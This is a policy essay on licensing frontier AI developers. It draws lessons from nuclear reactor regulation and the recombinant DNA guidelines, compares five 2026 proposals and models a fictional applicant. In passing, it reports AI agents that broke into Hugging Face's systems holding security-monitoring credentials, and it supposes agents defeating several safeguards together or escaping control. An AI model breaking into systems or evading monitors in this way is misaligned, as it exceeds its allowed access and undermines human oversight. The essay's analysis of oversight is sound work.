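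Another rule was to build reactors away from dense populations, so that a leak would harm fewer people. Utilities disliked this rule because they wanted plants close to their customers and had to buy the land in the exclusion zone around each reactor, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history on a personal website. They pressed manufacturers to add safety equipment, such as emergency cooling, so that the zone could be smaller. The AEC informally refused to allow reactors inside cities but became more willing to accept them near suburbs.

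The last barrier was the containment building, an often domed structure around the reactor. Engineers called this layering of protections "defense in depth". They didn't need to know exactly how often a pump would fail if there was a second pump and a thick wall behind it. But the approach works only if no single event can defeat all the layers.

### Early attempts to estimate the odds

The AEC did try to calculate the risk. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage if the coolant escaped and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. Estimating the probability of such an accident was harder, and attempts to do so gave very different answers (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

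| Estimate | Chance of a major accident, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Poll of experts, 1957 | About 1 in 1 million |
| Planning Research Corporation, mid-1960s | No more than 1 in 500 |
| Mix of judgment and failure data, mid-1960s | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1974 draft | 1 in 17,000, for a meltdown |

The AEC's staff found the third estimate useless because even its most pessimistic figure implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. The AEC left the mid-1960s figures unpublished and continued to rely on judgment.

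Meanwhile, reactors were quickly getting larger. In 1963 a utility ordered a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. By the time it began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, most of them of 800 to 1,100 megawatts. The industry's operating experience came from plants of about 200 megawatts or less, and engineers called designing larger plants from that experience "design by extrapolation". Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%.

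A larger core gives off more heat after a shutdown. In 1966 the AEC's advisers realized that melted fuel in a big reactor might burn through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor of the containment building, which they nicknamed the "China syndrome". A task force confirmed the following year that containment could fail if emergency cooling did, so the layers of defense weren't independent.

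Some advisers wanted stronger containment. General Electric, which made reactors, argued for more reliable emergency cooling instead, and the task force agreed. The AEC's 1965 draft design criteria had required containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The safety of large reactors now depended mainly on a cooling system that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

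### The emergency cooling dispute

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tried out emergency cooling on a small model reactor. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the break.

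The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one, and its water channels had a different design. The experiment therefore couldn't show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. But nobody had predicted the result, so it was good evidence against the methods engineers used to predict how real plants would behave. An unvalidated test can give good reason to doubt a claim that a system is safe, even if the test isn't reliable enough to show whether the system is safe.

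The AEC first tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it published interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, which would force some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC then held 135 days of public hearings, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one.

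The hearings were a reasonable way to test the rule, but they badly damaged the AEC because its own experts disagreed in public. Critics already thought that an agency responsible for promoting nuclear power couldn't regulate it fairly. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the NRC.

### What the Reactor Safety Study found

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. The project employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. It used fault trees, which start from a failure, such as no water reaching the core, and work backward through the combinations of breakdowns and mistakes that could cause it. Analysts estimate the probability of each small failure from operating records and then combine these estimates.

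Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail about once in 10,000 attempts. But if a fire also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000. The second pump doesn't protect against the fire, which accounts for most of the risk. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single cause a common-cause failure. One nearly happened in March 1975, when a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables that controlled the plant's safety systems.

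The study's draft, published in August 1974, estimated the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the one in a million the AEC had long assumed. With 1,000 reactors, a number experts used in such calculations at the time, that rate would mean a meltdown about every 17 years. The study predicted little harm to the public from a meltdown, so its figure isn't directly comparable with earlier estimates for major accidents.

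The study also found that small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that the AEC had built its rules around. General Electric had warned in the 1960s that small mishaps could lead to serious accidents, but at the time it was also asking the AEC to relax its containment requirements.

Critics attacked the study's calculations and the confident tone of its summary. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of the project, an outside review praised its methods but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators didn't realize the reactor was losing coolant and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted.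 The accident combined a small leak with human error, much as the study had warned.

The containment building held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped, and Walker and Wellock report that careful studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that could be traced to the accident. The AEC had planned for a different kind of accident, but the extra barrier it required behind the cooling system still protected the public. This doesn't show that containment would have survived a complete meltdown, which worried the AEC's advisers in 1966.

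Afterward, the NRC gave small failures more attention and required better operator training, in addition to the control-room staffing minimum. It also found that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

### Gene splicing

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked other scientists to postpone two types of gene-splicing (recombinant DNA) experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The request, which had no legal force, arose partly from a fear that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire genes that let it spread disease.

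The following February, 155 people, including 21 from the news media, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes how participants debated the proposed rules section by section and voted by show of hands. They disagreed about how to assess the risks, but almost everyone accepted that each experiment needed adequate containment. Their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), proposed four levels of containment.

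| Judged risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Copying harmless DNA from a cold-blooded animal in bacteria | Limited access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from a warm-blooded animal in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
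| High | Making a very dangerous germ resistant to a useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The organizers set stricter rules for DNA from warm-blooded animals because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They called the four levels "interim assignments" that scientists would revise with experience. They also wanted scientists to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes for toxins.

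The weakened bacteria served as biological containment. Scientists could breed strains that struggled to survive outside a laboratory, so an escaped microbe would probably die. The participants thought these strains could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude and planned to share them freely.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a laboratory built for germs that could cause epidemics. Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee behind the guidelines had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

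The NIH guidelines were conditions of research funding, not licenses. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that they at first bound only research that the NIH paid for. Other federal agencies then adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have licensed researchers and laboratories. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

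### Relaxing the gene-splicing rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory bacterium, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. But the NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules, and the rules stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. One lawsuit in that period sought to stop an experiment meant to measure the risk.

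The December 1978 version of the NIH guidelines included a procedure for changing them. The NIH had to publish a proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director then decided. In January 1980 the NIH reduced the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines. By then David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organizers, had proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

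Johnson reported that after ten years of experience many people believed the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. But scientists had gained much of that experience while using containment, so a clean record alone couldn't show that the precautions were unnecessary. The knowledge that K-12 was poorly equipped to cause an epidemic was a better reason to relax the rules, because it didn't depend on that record.

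### How the two sets of rules compare

Neither the AEC nor the NIH could measure the danger, so both chose their first levels of precaution by expert judgment. The experts could usually explain why one precaution was stricter than another, but not why it was exactly that strict. The AEC chose its limits on routine radiation from power plants differently. It set the public's limit at one-tenth of the limit for workers, and in 1971, without new proof that the old limits were dangerous, it proposed design goals that cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100. Much tighter goals were achievable because in 1968 most plants had released less than 3% of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1% in gases.

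People on both sides of the nuclear debate objected to the reactor rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought them too weak, while General Electric wanted looser containment requirements in return for more reliable cooling. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, made the most direct case that such rules were arbitrary. He was dissatisfied with regulation based on a few chosen accidents and proposed considering a whole range of them, with a limit that required larger releases of radioactivity to be less likely.

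Farmer's approach needed reliable probabilities, which regulators didn't yet have. AEC staff adopted an informal goal that the chance of a major accident should be at most one in a million, and at most one in 10 million for any single scenario, but nobody could verify that a plant met it. General Electric put the odds of one scenario, in which a reactor fails to shut down during a disturbance, at less than one in 400 trillion. AEC staff put the failure rate of shutdown systems at one in 1,000. The numerical goals didn't settle the dispute, which lasted another 15 years.

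Biologists found the gene-splicing rules needlessly strict, while the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all gene-splicing research. But Fredrickson recalled that opponents focused less on the rules' content than on the procedures for changing and administering them. The NIH might have avoided some of this trouble by including a revision procedure from the start.

Later evidence suggests that the reactor rules neglected some of the most likely accidents, while the gene-splicing rules were stricter than necessary. The NIH could correct its mistake fairly easily, because a laboratory can stop using a safety cabinet in a day, but reactor owners had to change equipment in plants that took years to build. The NRC says it eventually began to combine probabilities with engineering judgment.

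### Where these histories mislead about AI

Rasmussen's team could calculate a reactor's risk because companies record the failures of its pumps, valves and other parts. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. A regulator could still draw a fault tree for the system around the model, including its monitors, its access controls and the person who can stop a run. But an AI agent, unlike a pump, can try to defeat several safeguards, which could make them fail together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had access to credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring.

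Containment is also harder to apply to AI. A reactor can make electricity while its fuel stays inside a sealed building, but a developer earns money from a model by letting it answer customers and use outside software. The developer could keep a dangerous model on an isolated network during testing, but would have to give up much of that isolation to release it.

The relaxation of the gene-splicing rules is a poor precedent for AI. Most biologists used the same weak bacterium, K-12, so one finding about it applied to about 80% of their studies. AI developers replace their models within months, and a finding about one may not apply to the next. New models are also usually more capable, so a regulator that relaxed its rules after several years without serious harm might do so just as the models became able to cause it.

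The NIH also had more influence over the people it regulated, because it paid for their research. Frontier developers raise their own money, so a government can't rely on funding conditions to control them. Most biotechnology companies followed the NIH rules voluntarily, but they had far less to lose by complying than an AI developer would by holding back a leading model while competitors release theirs.

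Early rules can also last a long time. The 1978 version of the NIH's guidelines allowed for their eventual elimination, but the NIH published new versions in *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) and was still revising them in 2002, a quarter of a century after the first edition. That doesn't prove the rules had become useless, since the NIH had already removed many of the original restrictions.

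A rule that misses a danger may be harder to correct than one that is too strict. Biologists complained about the NIH's rules almost immediately because they interrupted their work. Utilities had much less reason to complain that the AEC was ignoring small leaks, since a stricter rule would have cost them money. The Reactor Safety Study identified the problem in 1974, but the NRC didn't give it serious attention until after Three Mile Island. An AI regulator should expect the same imbalance, because developers will report unnecessary requirements but have little reason to point out missing ones.

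## How would these conditions combine into one license?

Five current proposals use some of the conditions that a regulator can check without a validated test. Two are licenses, and the other three impose duties but let developers go ahead without official approval.

### Five proposals

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group, proposes an independent US agency that would issue three kinds of license. A developer would need a training license for any run above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to present a plan for managing the risks and shutting the model down. A data center that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which takes about 100 H100 chips, would need a compute license, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. A company building an application on a licensed model would also need a license, and would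 have to declare what the application is for.

Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a federal charter for AI companies in October 2026, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Each company would need an independent chief safety officer and a safety specialist on its board. Jayapal has published a framework rather than a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

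Australia announced six duties for frontier developers on November 10, along with the review of OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the government has not set a date for the legislation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require large developers to register but would not license them. They could not build or run a frontier model without a current "disclosure statement", but the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting it. The bill would license the private organizations that check the largest developers.

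Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes duties to test models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, with regular reviews by outside evaluators.

In the table, a dash means that the published description mentions no such condition.

| | ControlAI | Jayapal | Australia | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
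|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **License or duties** | License | License | Duties | Duties for developers, license for verifiers | Duties |
| **Compute** | Data centers track chips and check customers | – | – | – | – |
| **Security** | Standards set by the agency | – | Security controls | Plan must cover model weights | – |
| **Fitness** | – | Ownership limits, sworn certifications | – | Disclosure of owners | – |
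| **Incident reports** | – | – | "Quickly" | Within 72 hours | Major incidents |
| **Staff** | – | Chief safety officer | – | Auditor reviews who is in charge | Whistleblower protection |
| **Risk process** | Risk and shutdown plans | Duty to find and prevent harm | Published framework | Published framework, audited yearly | Published safety plan |
| **Remaining capability tests** | Bans on certain abilities | Government testing before release | Independent evaluations | Developer's own risk thresholds | Tests for serious risks |

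All five proposals still use capability tests, and the two licenses rely on them for some of their most important decisions. Under Jayapal's framework, a high-risk system would have to pass safety tests in an isolated government facility before release. ControlAI would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and an inspector could enforce that ban only by measuring the AI's capabilities. It would also forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, which an inspector could check without a test. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a strict reading of that ban would stop work at Anthropic as soon as the law took effect.

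The proposals that don't include a license use more of the other conditions. A legislature could make those duties conditions of a license, but it would have to decide how they fit together.

### Pass every condition, or reach a total score?

A regulator could score each condition and set a pass mark for the total. But a developer could then offset weakness in one area with strength in another, which is not reasonable for safeguards against different dangers. Suppose security counts for 30% of the total, everything else counts for 70%, and the pass mark is 70. A developer that scores 20 out of 100 on security and 95 on everything else gets 72.5 and receives its license, although a competent thief could steal its model and excellent incident reports would not undo the theft. The regulator would also have to justify the 30% weight, and no study shows whether it should be 20% or 50%.

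Requiring applicants to pass every condition avoids that problem, but it also means that one mistaken failure is enough to deny a license. If inspectors wrongly fail a qualified applicant 10% of the time on each of five conditions, and the errors are independent, 41% of qualified applicants will fail at least one.

A better design would set a minimum for every condition and give applicants a fixed time to repair small failures. The regulator could still score how far applicants exceed the minimums, but use the scores only to decide how often to inspect. If it weighted the conditions badly, the result would be a few unnecessary inspections.

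### Company, training run or release

Jayapal would license the company, while ControlAI would license training runs, data centers and applications. The choice matters because different facts are available at each stage.

A company license suits facts that change slowly, such as ownership, building security and the reporting system. A license for a training run can also cover the declared amount of compute and the particular data center. A license for each release is hardest to decide without a validated test, because the main new thing at release is the model itself.

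Updates also complicate release licenses. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out that developers update their models often and that an update can change the risks. Regulators would have to decide which updates require a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024 and has begun exploring a partial solution. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", and the original approval covers limited updates within that plan.

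An AI license could work similarly. The developer would list the routine changes it expects to make and return to the regulator only for other changes. The FRONTIER Act's examples of a "substantial modification" would be a good start for that second group. They include publishing a model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it, both of which an inspector can recognize without running a test.

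The simplest combination is a license for the company, a notice of the size of each large training run before it starts, and a short check before release that the promised safeguards are working.

### Renewal and expiry

Jayapal's charters would need reapproval every ten years. That interval may suit a bank, but frontier training compute has been doubling about every six months. The trend probably can't last a decade, but two more years of it would increase compute 16-fold and could make a developer's original security and risk plan obsolete. The quarterly certifications would help, although the company itself would make them. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to renew their disclosure statements every year, or sooner if the ownership of a model changes.

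A license that expires also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show again that it meets the conditions. Without an expiry date, the regulator would have to prove that something is wrong in order to revoke the license. Expiry helps an agency with few staff, but it lets officials punish a company by ignoring its renewal application. If the developer applied on time, the old license should therefore stay in force until the regulator decides.

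A provisional license, such as one that lets a newcomer train a model but not release it, needs an end date and a published list of what the developer must do to get the full license. Without them, a regulator can use the label "provisional" to approve an application that lacks evidence, as the AEC did with "conditional" when it approved the breeder reactor near Detroit.

### Grounds for suspension

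Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and would have to describe the practices that create the risk and state what would get the order lifted. A final order would also need a written finding with its factual basis. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Lutnick's June 12 letter gave no specifics and would not have met these requirements.

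Anthropic's draft would make suspension much harder. According to Baker Botts, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. At the other extreme, under Jayapal's proposal, federal inspectors could order a shutdown directly.

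Events in 2026 support both worries. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and a court might take longer than that to hear a case. But in June, an official acting alone cut off all users of two Anthropic models for 18 days. A reasonable rule would let the official act first and require a judge to review the order within days.

A license would also give the regulator simpler grounds for acting. An official who wants to suspend a model for imminent catastrophic risk has to argue about how dangerous the model is. Under a license, the official could instead use the company's own records to prove that it had lied, switched off a monitor or let its security lapse. The regulator's response should be proportionate to the violation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict only certain users or uses, and a license could do the same, so that a late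 report doesn't shut down a product that millions of people rely on.

### Who checks?

ControlAI's plan relies on government staff. Jayapal would add certified nonprofits, and Anthropic's evaluators would have to register with the Department of Commerce. The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring licenses for its "independent verification organizations".

A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organizations. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether the fixes were good enough. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had reported the fault and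 the developer had ignored its advice.

That rule gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But the developer still chooses the verifier, and the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves willful misconduct. The main penalty for a careless verifier is therefore losing its license, probably after the harm has happened.

A verifier would also have to show that its methods ensure "acceptable" control of catastrophic risk. Under the bill, this means precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability of each. Nobody can calculate that probability. A supporter from Fathom, the organization that developed the idea, concedes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". For now, it would be more honest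 to license verifiers to check security, records, drills and staffing.

A federal license could also limit what states do. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Jayapal would let states adopt stricter rules, which could make up for a federal condition that was too weak.

### An invented applicant

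Suppose a country has adopted a license of this kind, and a fictional company called Larkfield applies. Larkfield spends just over the $1 billion a year on AI that triggers the license requirement, and it wants to use 20,000 rented chips for a 90-day run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Condition | Requirement | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run size | Declared in advance | Rental contract matches the declared 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Pass |
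| Security | RAND's 262 controls for SL3 | 251 in place, and two of the 11 missing ones concern backup copies of the weights | Repair |
| Fitness | No proven lie to a regulator in five years | None found | Pass |
| Incidents | At least 90% of planted incidents caught within a day | 17 of 20 caught | Borderline |
| Staff | Enough reviewers to read every alarm | 14 reviewers for work that needs 12 | Pass |
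| Risk process | A safeguard for every listed danger, and an executive who can block a release | Both in place | Pass |

Larkfield has to fix the two controls on backup copies before training starts, because a thief could steal a half-trained model. It has 90 days to fix the other nine. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 idle chips cost about $29 million a month, so the company has a good reason to finish quickly.

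The drill is harder to judge because 20 planted incidents are too few to show much. Larkfield caught 17 (85%) and needed 18 (90%). A company that really catches 90% of incidents would catch 17 or fewer about a third of the time, and one that catches only 85% would still reach 18 about 40% of the time. If the regulator refused Larkfield because of this result, it could be punishing bad luck rather than bad monitoring.

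The regulator therefore issues a provisional license. Larkfield may train the model, but can't release it or let it use outside software until the company catches at least 180 of 200 planted incidents in a drill. A company that catches 85% of incidents on average would pass only about 3% of the time. Larkfield catches 186 and passes. If it had caught 178, the regulator would have extended the provisional license and repeated the drill.

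When the model is finished, Larkfield applies its own safety framework, which requires extra filters for any model that completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 19% on the first run and 23% when staff repeat the test with slightly different instructions. The regulator can't tell which figure is right, or whether 20% marks any real change in danger. But its published rules require the stricter treatment when repeated tests give results on both sides of a developer's own limit, so Larkfield adds the filters and releases the model.

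### What the license would miss

Three weeks later, criminals connect Larkfield's model to several ordinary hacking programs and discover that the combination can break into hospital networks. Larkfield's staff had tested the model alone and with their own tools, but had not thought of this combination. The company released a dangerous model even though it had told the truth, protected its weights and hired enough people.

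The license would help after the release. Larkfield's monitors would probably notice the attacks sooner, the person on duty could cut off the criminals' accounts, and the regulator would hear about them within days. These measures would not help if Larkfield had published the weights.

A license can also create false confidence. A hospital might assume that a licensed model had been found safe, when inspectors had only approved its developer's practices. The regulator should therefore describe the license as approval of those practices and forbid companies from advertising it as proof that a model is safe.

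### Using the license to build better tests

Licensing could produce the evidence that researchers need to validate a capability test. The regulator would require every licensee to run the same tests before release, then record how people used each model and which models contributed to harm.

If ten developers each released four models a year, there would be 200 models after five years. Researchers could split these by test score into a higher-scoring 100 and a lower-scoring 100. If 15 of the high scorers and five of the low scorers had contributed to a serious cyberattack, the test would probably be measuring something real, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The researchers would then have to check the pattern on new models.

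Several things could spoil the results. If the regulator blocked every model with a high score, nobody would learn whether those models would have caused harm. Researchers would also have to adjust for how well each developer detects incidents and how widely people use each model. Five years of data might validate a test for common kinds of misuse, but probably not one for a catastrophe that had never happened.

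Researchers also need access to the data. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress only anonymous, combined information about incidents, and would exempt verifiers' reports from public-records requests. These limits would protect trade secrets and keep useful information from attackers, but they would also prevent outsiders from checking whether a test works. A license could instead give vetted researchers confidential access.

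The regulator could also learn which of its conditions work. It could hold unannounced drills in randomly chosen months, much as OSHA once chose some of its inspections at random, and then compare how quickly developers detect real incidents after months with and without drills.

### The case against licensing

Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can make licensing work. Officials can write good standards for a product when they know how people will use it. Crash tests, for example, simulate common road accidents, but a general-purpose model has no fixed task to simulate. The best reply is that many conditions on the developer don't depend on the model's use. Locks and logs protect the weights equally well whatever customers use the model for. Guha and colleagues could answer that compliance must also be reasonably likely to reduce the harm. Weight security is clearly connected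 to theft, but the evidence that staffing and risk plans reduce harm comes mostly from other industries.

Critics also doubt that an agency could keep up with new models. The FDA's median review of a drug application took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median was 10.1 months for standard applications, and researchers suspected that the agency had saved time by accepting weaker evidence. Ten months is longer than many frontier models stay at the frontier. A company license would avoid most of this delay, because the regulator would review about ten developers instead of every model, and fees could pay for the staff.

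Evasion is a harder problem. Guha and colleagues note that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so more developers, some of them abroad, could build something worth licensing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because the cost of building it keeps falling. They also think that trying to do so makes society more fragile, since everyone would depend on the same few companies. They would rather strengthen defenses against attackers, whichever model the attackers use.

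Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong argument against a license meant to keep models scarce, but a license can also be useful by governing the few developers who reach a new ability first, when defenders have had no time to prepare. That advantage is temporary because training gets cheaper. Larkfield's run costs about $86 million in chip rental, and if better methods keep cutting the compute needed to a third each year, an equally good model will cost under $10 million two years later. A license could give defenders perhaps a year or two, and the government would need to use that time to work on the defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

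Guha and colleagues also warn that licensing protects established companies. Bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.141 billion, and the pharmaceutical industry is known for limited competition. Researchers have linked lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will require licenses for health care jobs. Research on occupational licensing also suggests that stricter requirements improve service quality less and less, although quality did improve in some previously unregulated health professions. That is a reason to keep the number of conditions small.

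Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, raised a similar concern in September 2026, shortly after Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. According to Mondaq, Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", or building barriers against new competitors.

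A high size threshold exempts small companies but doesn't protect the companies just above it. As Baker Botts describes it, Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If compliance costs $30 million a year, it takes 3% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion and 0.15% of the budget of one that spends $20 billion. The smaller developer is also the most likely to challenge the leaders. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by reserving its most expensive duty for the largest companies. A license could also reduce it by setting fees in proportion to spending and giving the regulator a deadline for each decision.

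Jayapal's charter has no lower limit, so it would burden startups the most. But she would also break up the largest companies. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that, when asked, Jayapal said Amazon's cloud division would have to choose between its infrastructure and its AI systems. It is unclear whether that would help competition more than the charter would hurt it, because the framework doesn't explain how the separation would apply to particular companies.

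Ferguson's suspicion is also a good reason to read companies' proposals closely. A company can write a good rule, and many of the duties in Anthropic's draft resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. But the draft would let only the Department of Commerce suspend a model, and only after going to court. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause, whatever its merits, because it lost two products in June to a letter from the Commerce Secretary.

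## Do these conditions avoid arbitrariness or move it?

A court reviewing a refused license would mostly ask whether the regulator had followed the law and its own procedures. A regulator could satisfy the court and still enforce a pointless rule. To answer the arbitrariness objection, the regulator must also give a reason that the refused applicant, or at least a fair-minded outsider, could accept. The table applies the four questions to the best version of each condition that a legislature could write today.

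| Condition | Known in advance? | Applied alike? | Connected to the harm? | Reason for the level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Yes | Yes, once the law settles how to count | Loosely | Yes for a trigger or a declared run size, no for a ceiling |
| **Weight security** | Yes, with published controls | Yes | Yes, to theft | Yes for stopping criminals, no for stopping the most capable states |
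| **Fitness** | Only with a closed list of facts | Only with equal audits | Indirectly, because the regulator relies on the company's word | Yes for a deliberate lie, no for a number of late reports |
| **Incident reporting** | Yes | Yes, with similar drills | Yes, to harm that grows with delay | Roughly, from how fast past incidents moved |
| **Staffing** | Yes | Only where the work is easy to define | Yes for alarm reviewers, loosely for researchers | Yes for reviewers, no for a research share |
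| **Risk process** | Yes for its required parts | Partly, since every plan differs | Partly | Yes for gaps in a plan, no for limits based on test scores |

Careful drafting resolves most of the problems in the first two columns, and every condition has some connection to harm. The main problem is in the last column. Almost every condition has one level that the regulator can defend and another that it can't, so the conditions answer the arbitrariness objection at some levels and only move it at others.

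### What a published rule gains

Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) describes a rule as a generalization that officials follow even when it gives the wrong answer. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds onto it. The alternative is to judge each case on its merits. Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour with one told only to "ensure safe driving". The first officer decides how fast a car was going, while the second also decides what counts as safe and whom to excuse.

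In June, the administration judged Anthropic reckless without having defined recklessness.

Schauer's case for a speed limit of 55 holds even if 55 isn't the right number, because an official who may depart from a rule will correct some of its mistakes and make some new ones. Suppose a published rule wrongly refuses one developer a license in a given year. Officials with discretion would license that developer but wrongly refuse two others, through misjudgment or political pressure. The rule is then better, even though everyone can see which company it wronged.

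Schauer doesn't claim that rules always work better than case-by-case discretion, because the size of the mistakes matters as well as their number. With frontier AI, one wrong approval could do more damage than many wrong refusals. That is a reason to let an official stop a model in an emergency, but a weak reason to let the same official decide the ordinary licensing conditions case by case.

Rules also settle who has the power to change them. Under the US Constitution, a senator must be at least 30, and Congress couldn't raise this to 35 on its own even if everyone agreed that 35 was wiser. For Schauer, if an institution may set a rule aside whenever it thinks the rule's purpose requires it, the rule isn't really a rule for that institution. A licensing law should therefore say who can change each level and stop them from changing it during an application. This doesn't justify the level,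 but it limits how far an official can act on a bad reason.

### Rules, standards and timing

Schauer thinks people often overstate the value of predictability. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) makes a more careful case for it, based on cost. Kaplow defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. A list of substances that nobody may pour into the water supply is a rule. A ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard, because a judge will decide later which substances were hazardous. Rules cost more to write because someone has to do the studies first, but they are then cheaper for companies to follow and for officials to apply.

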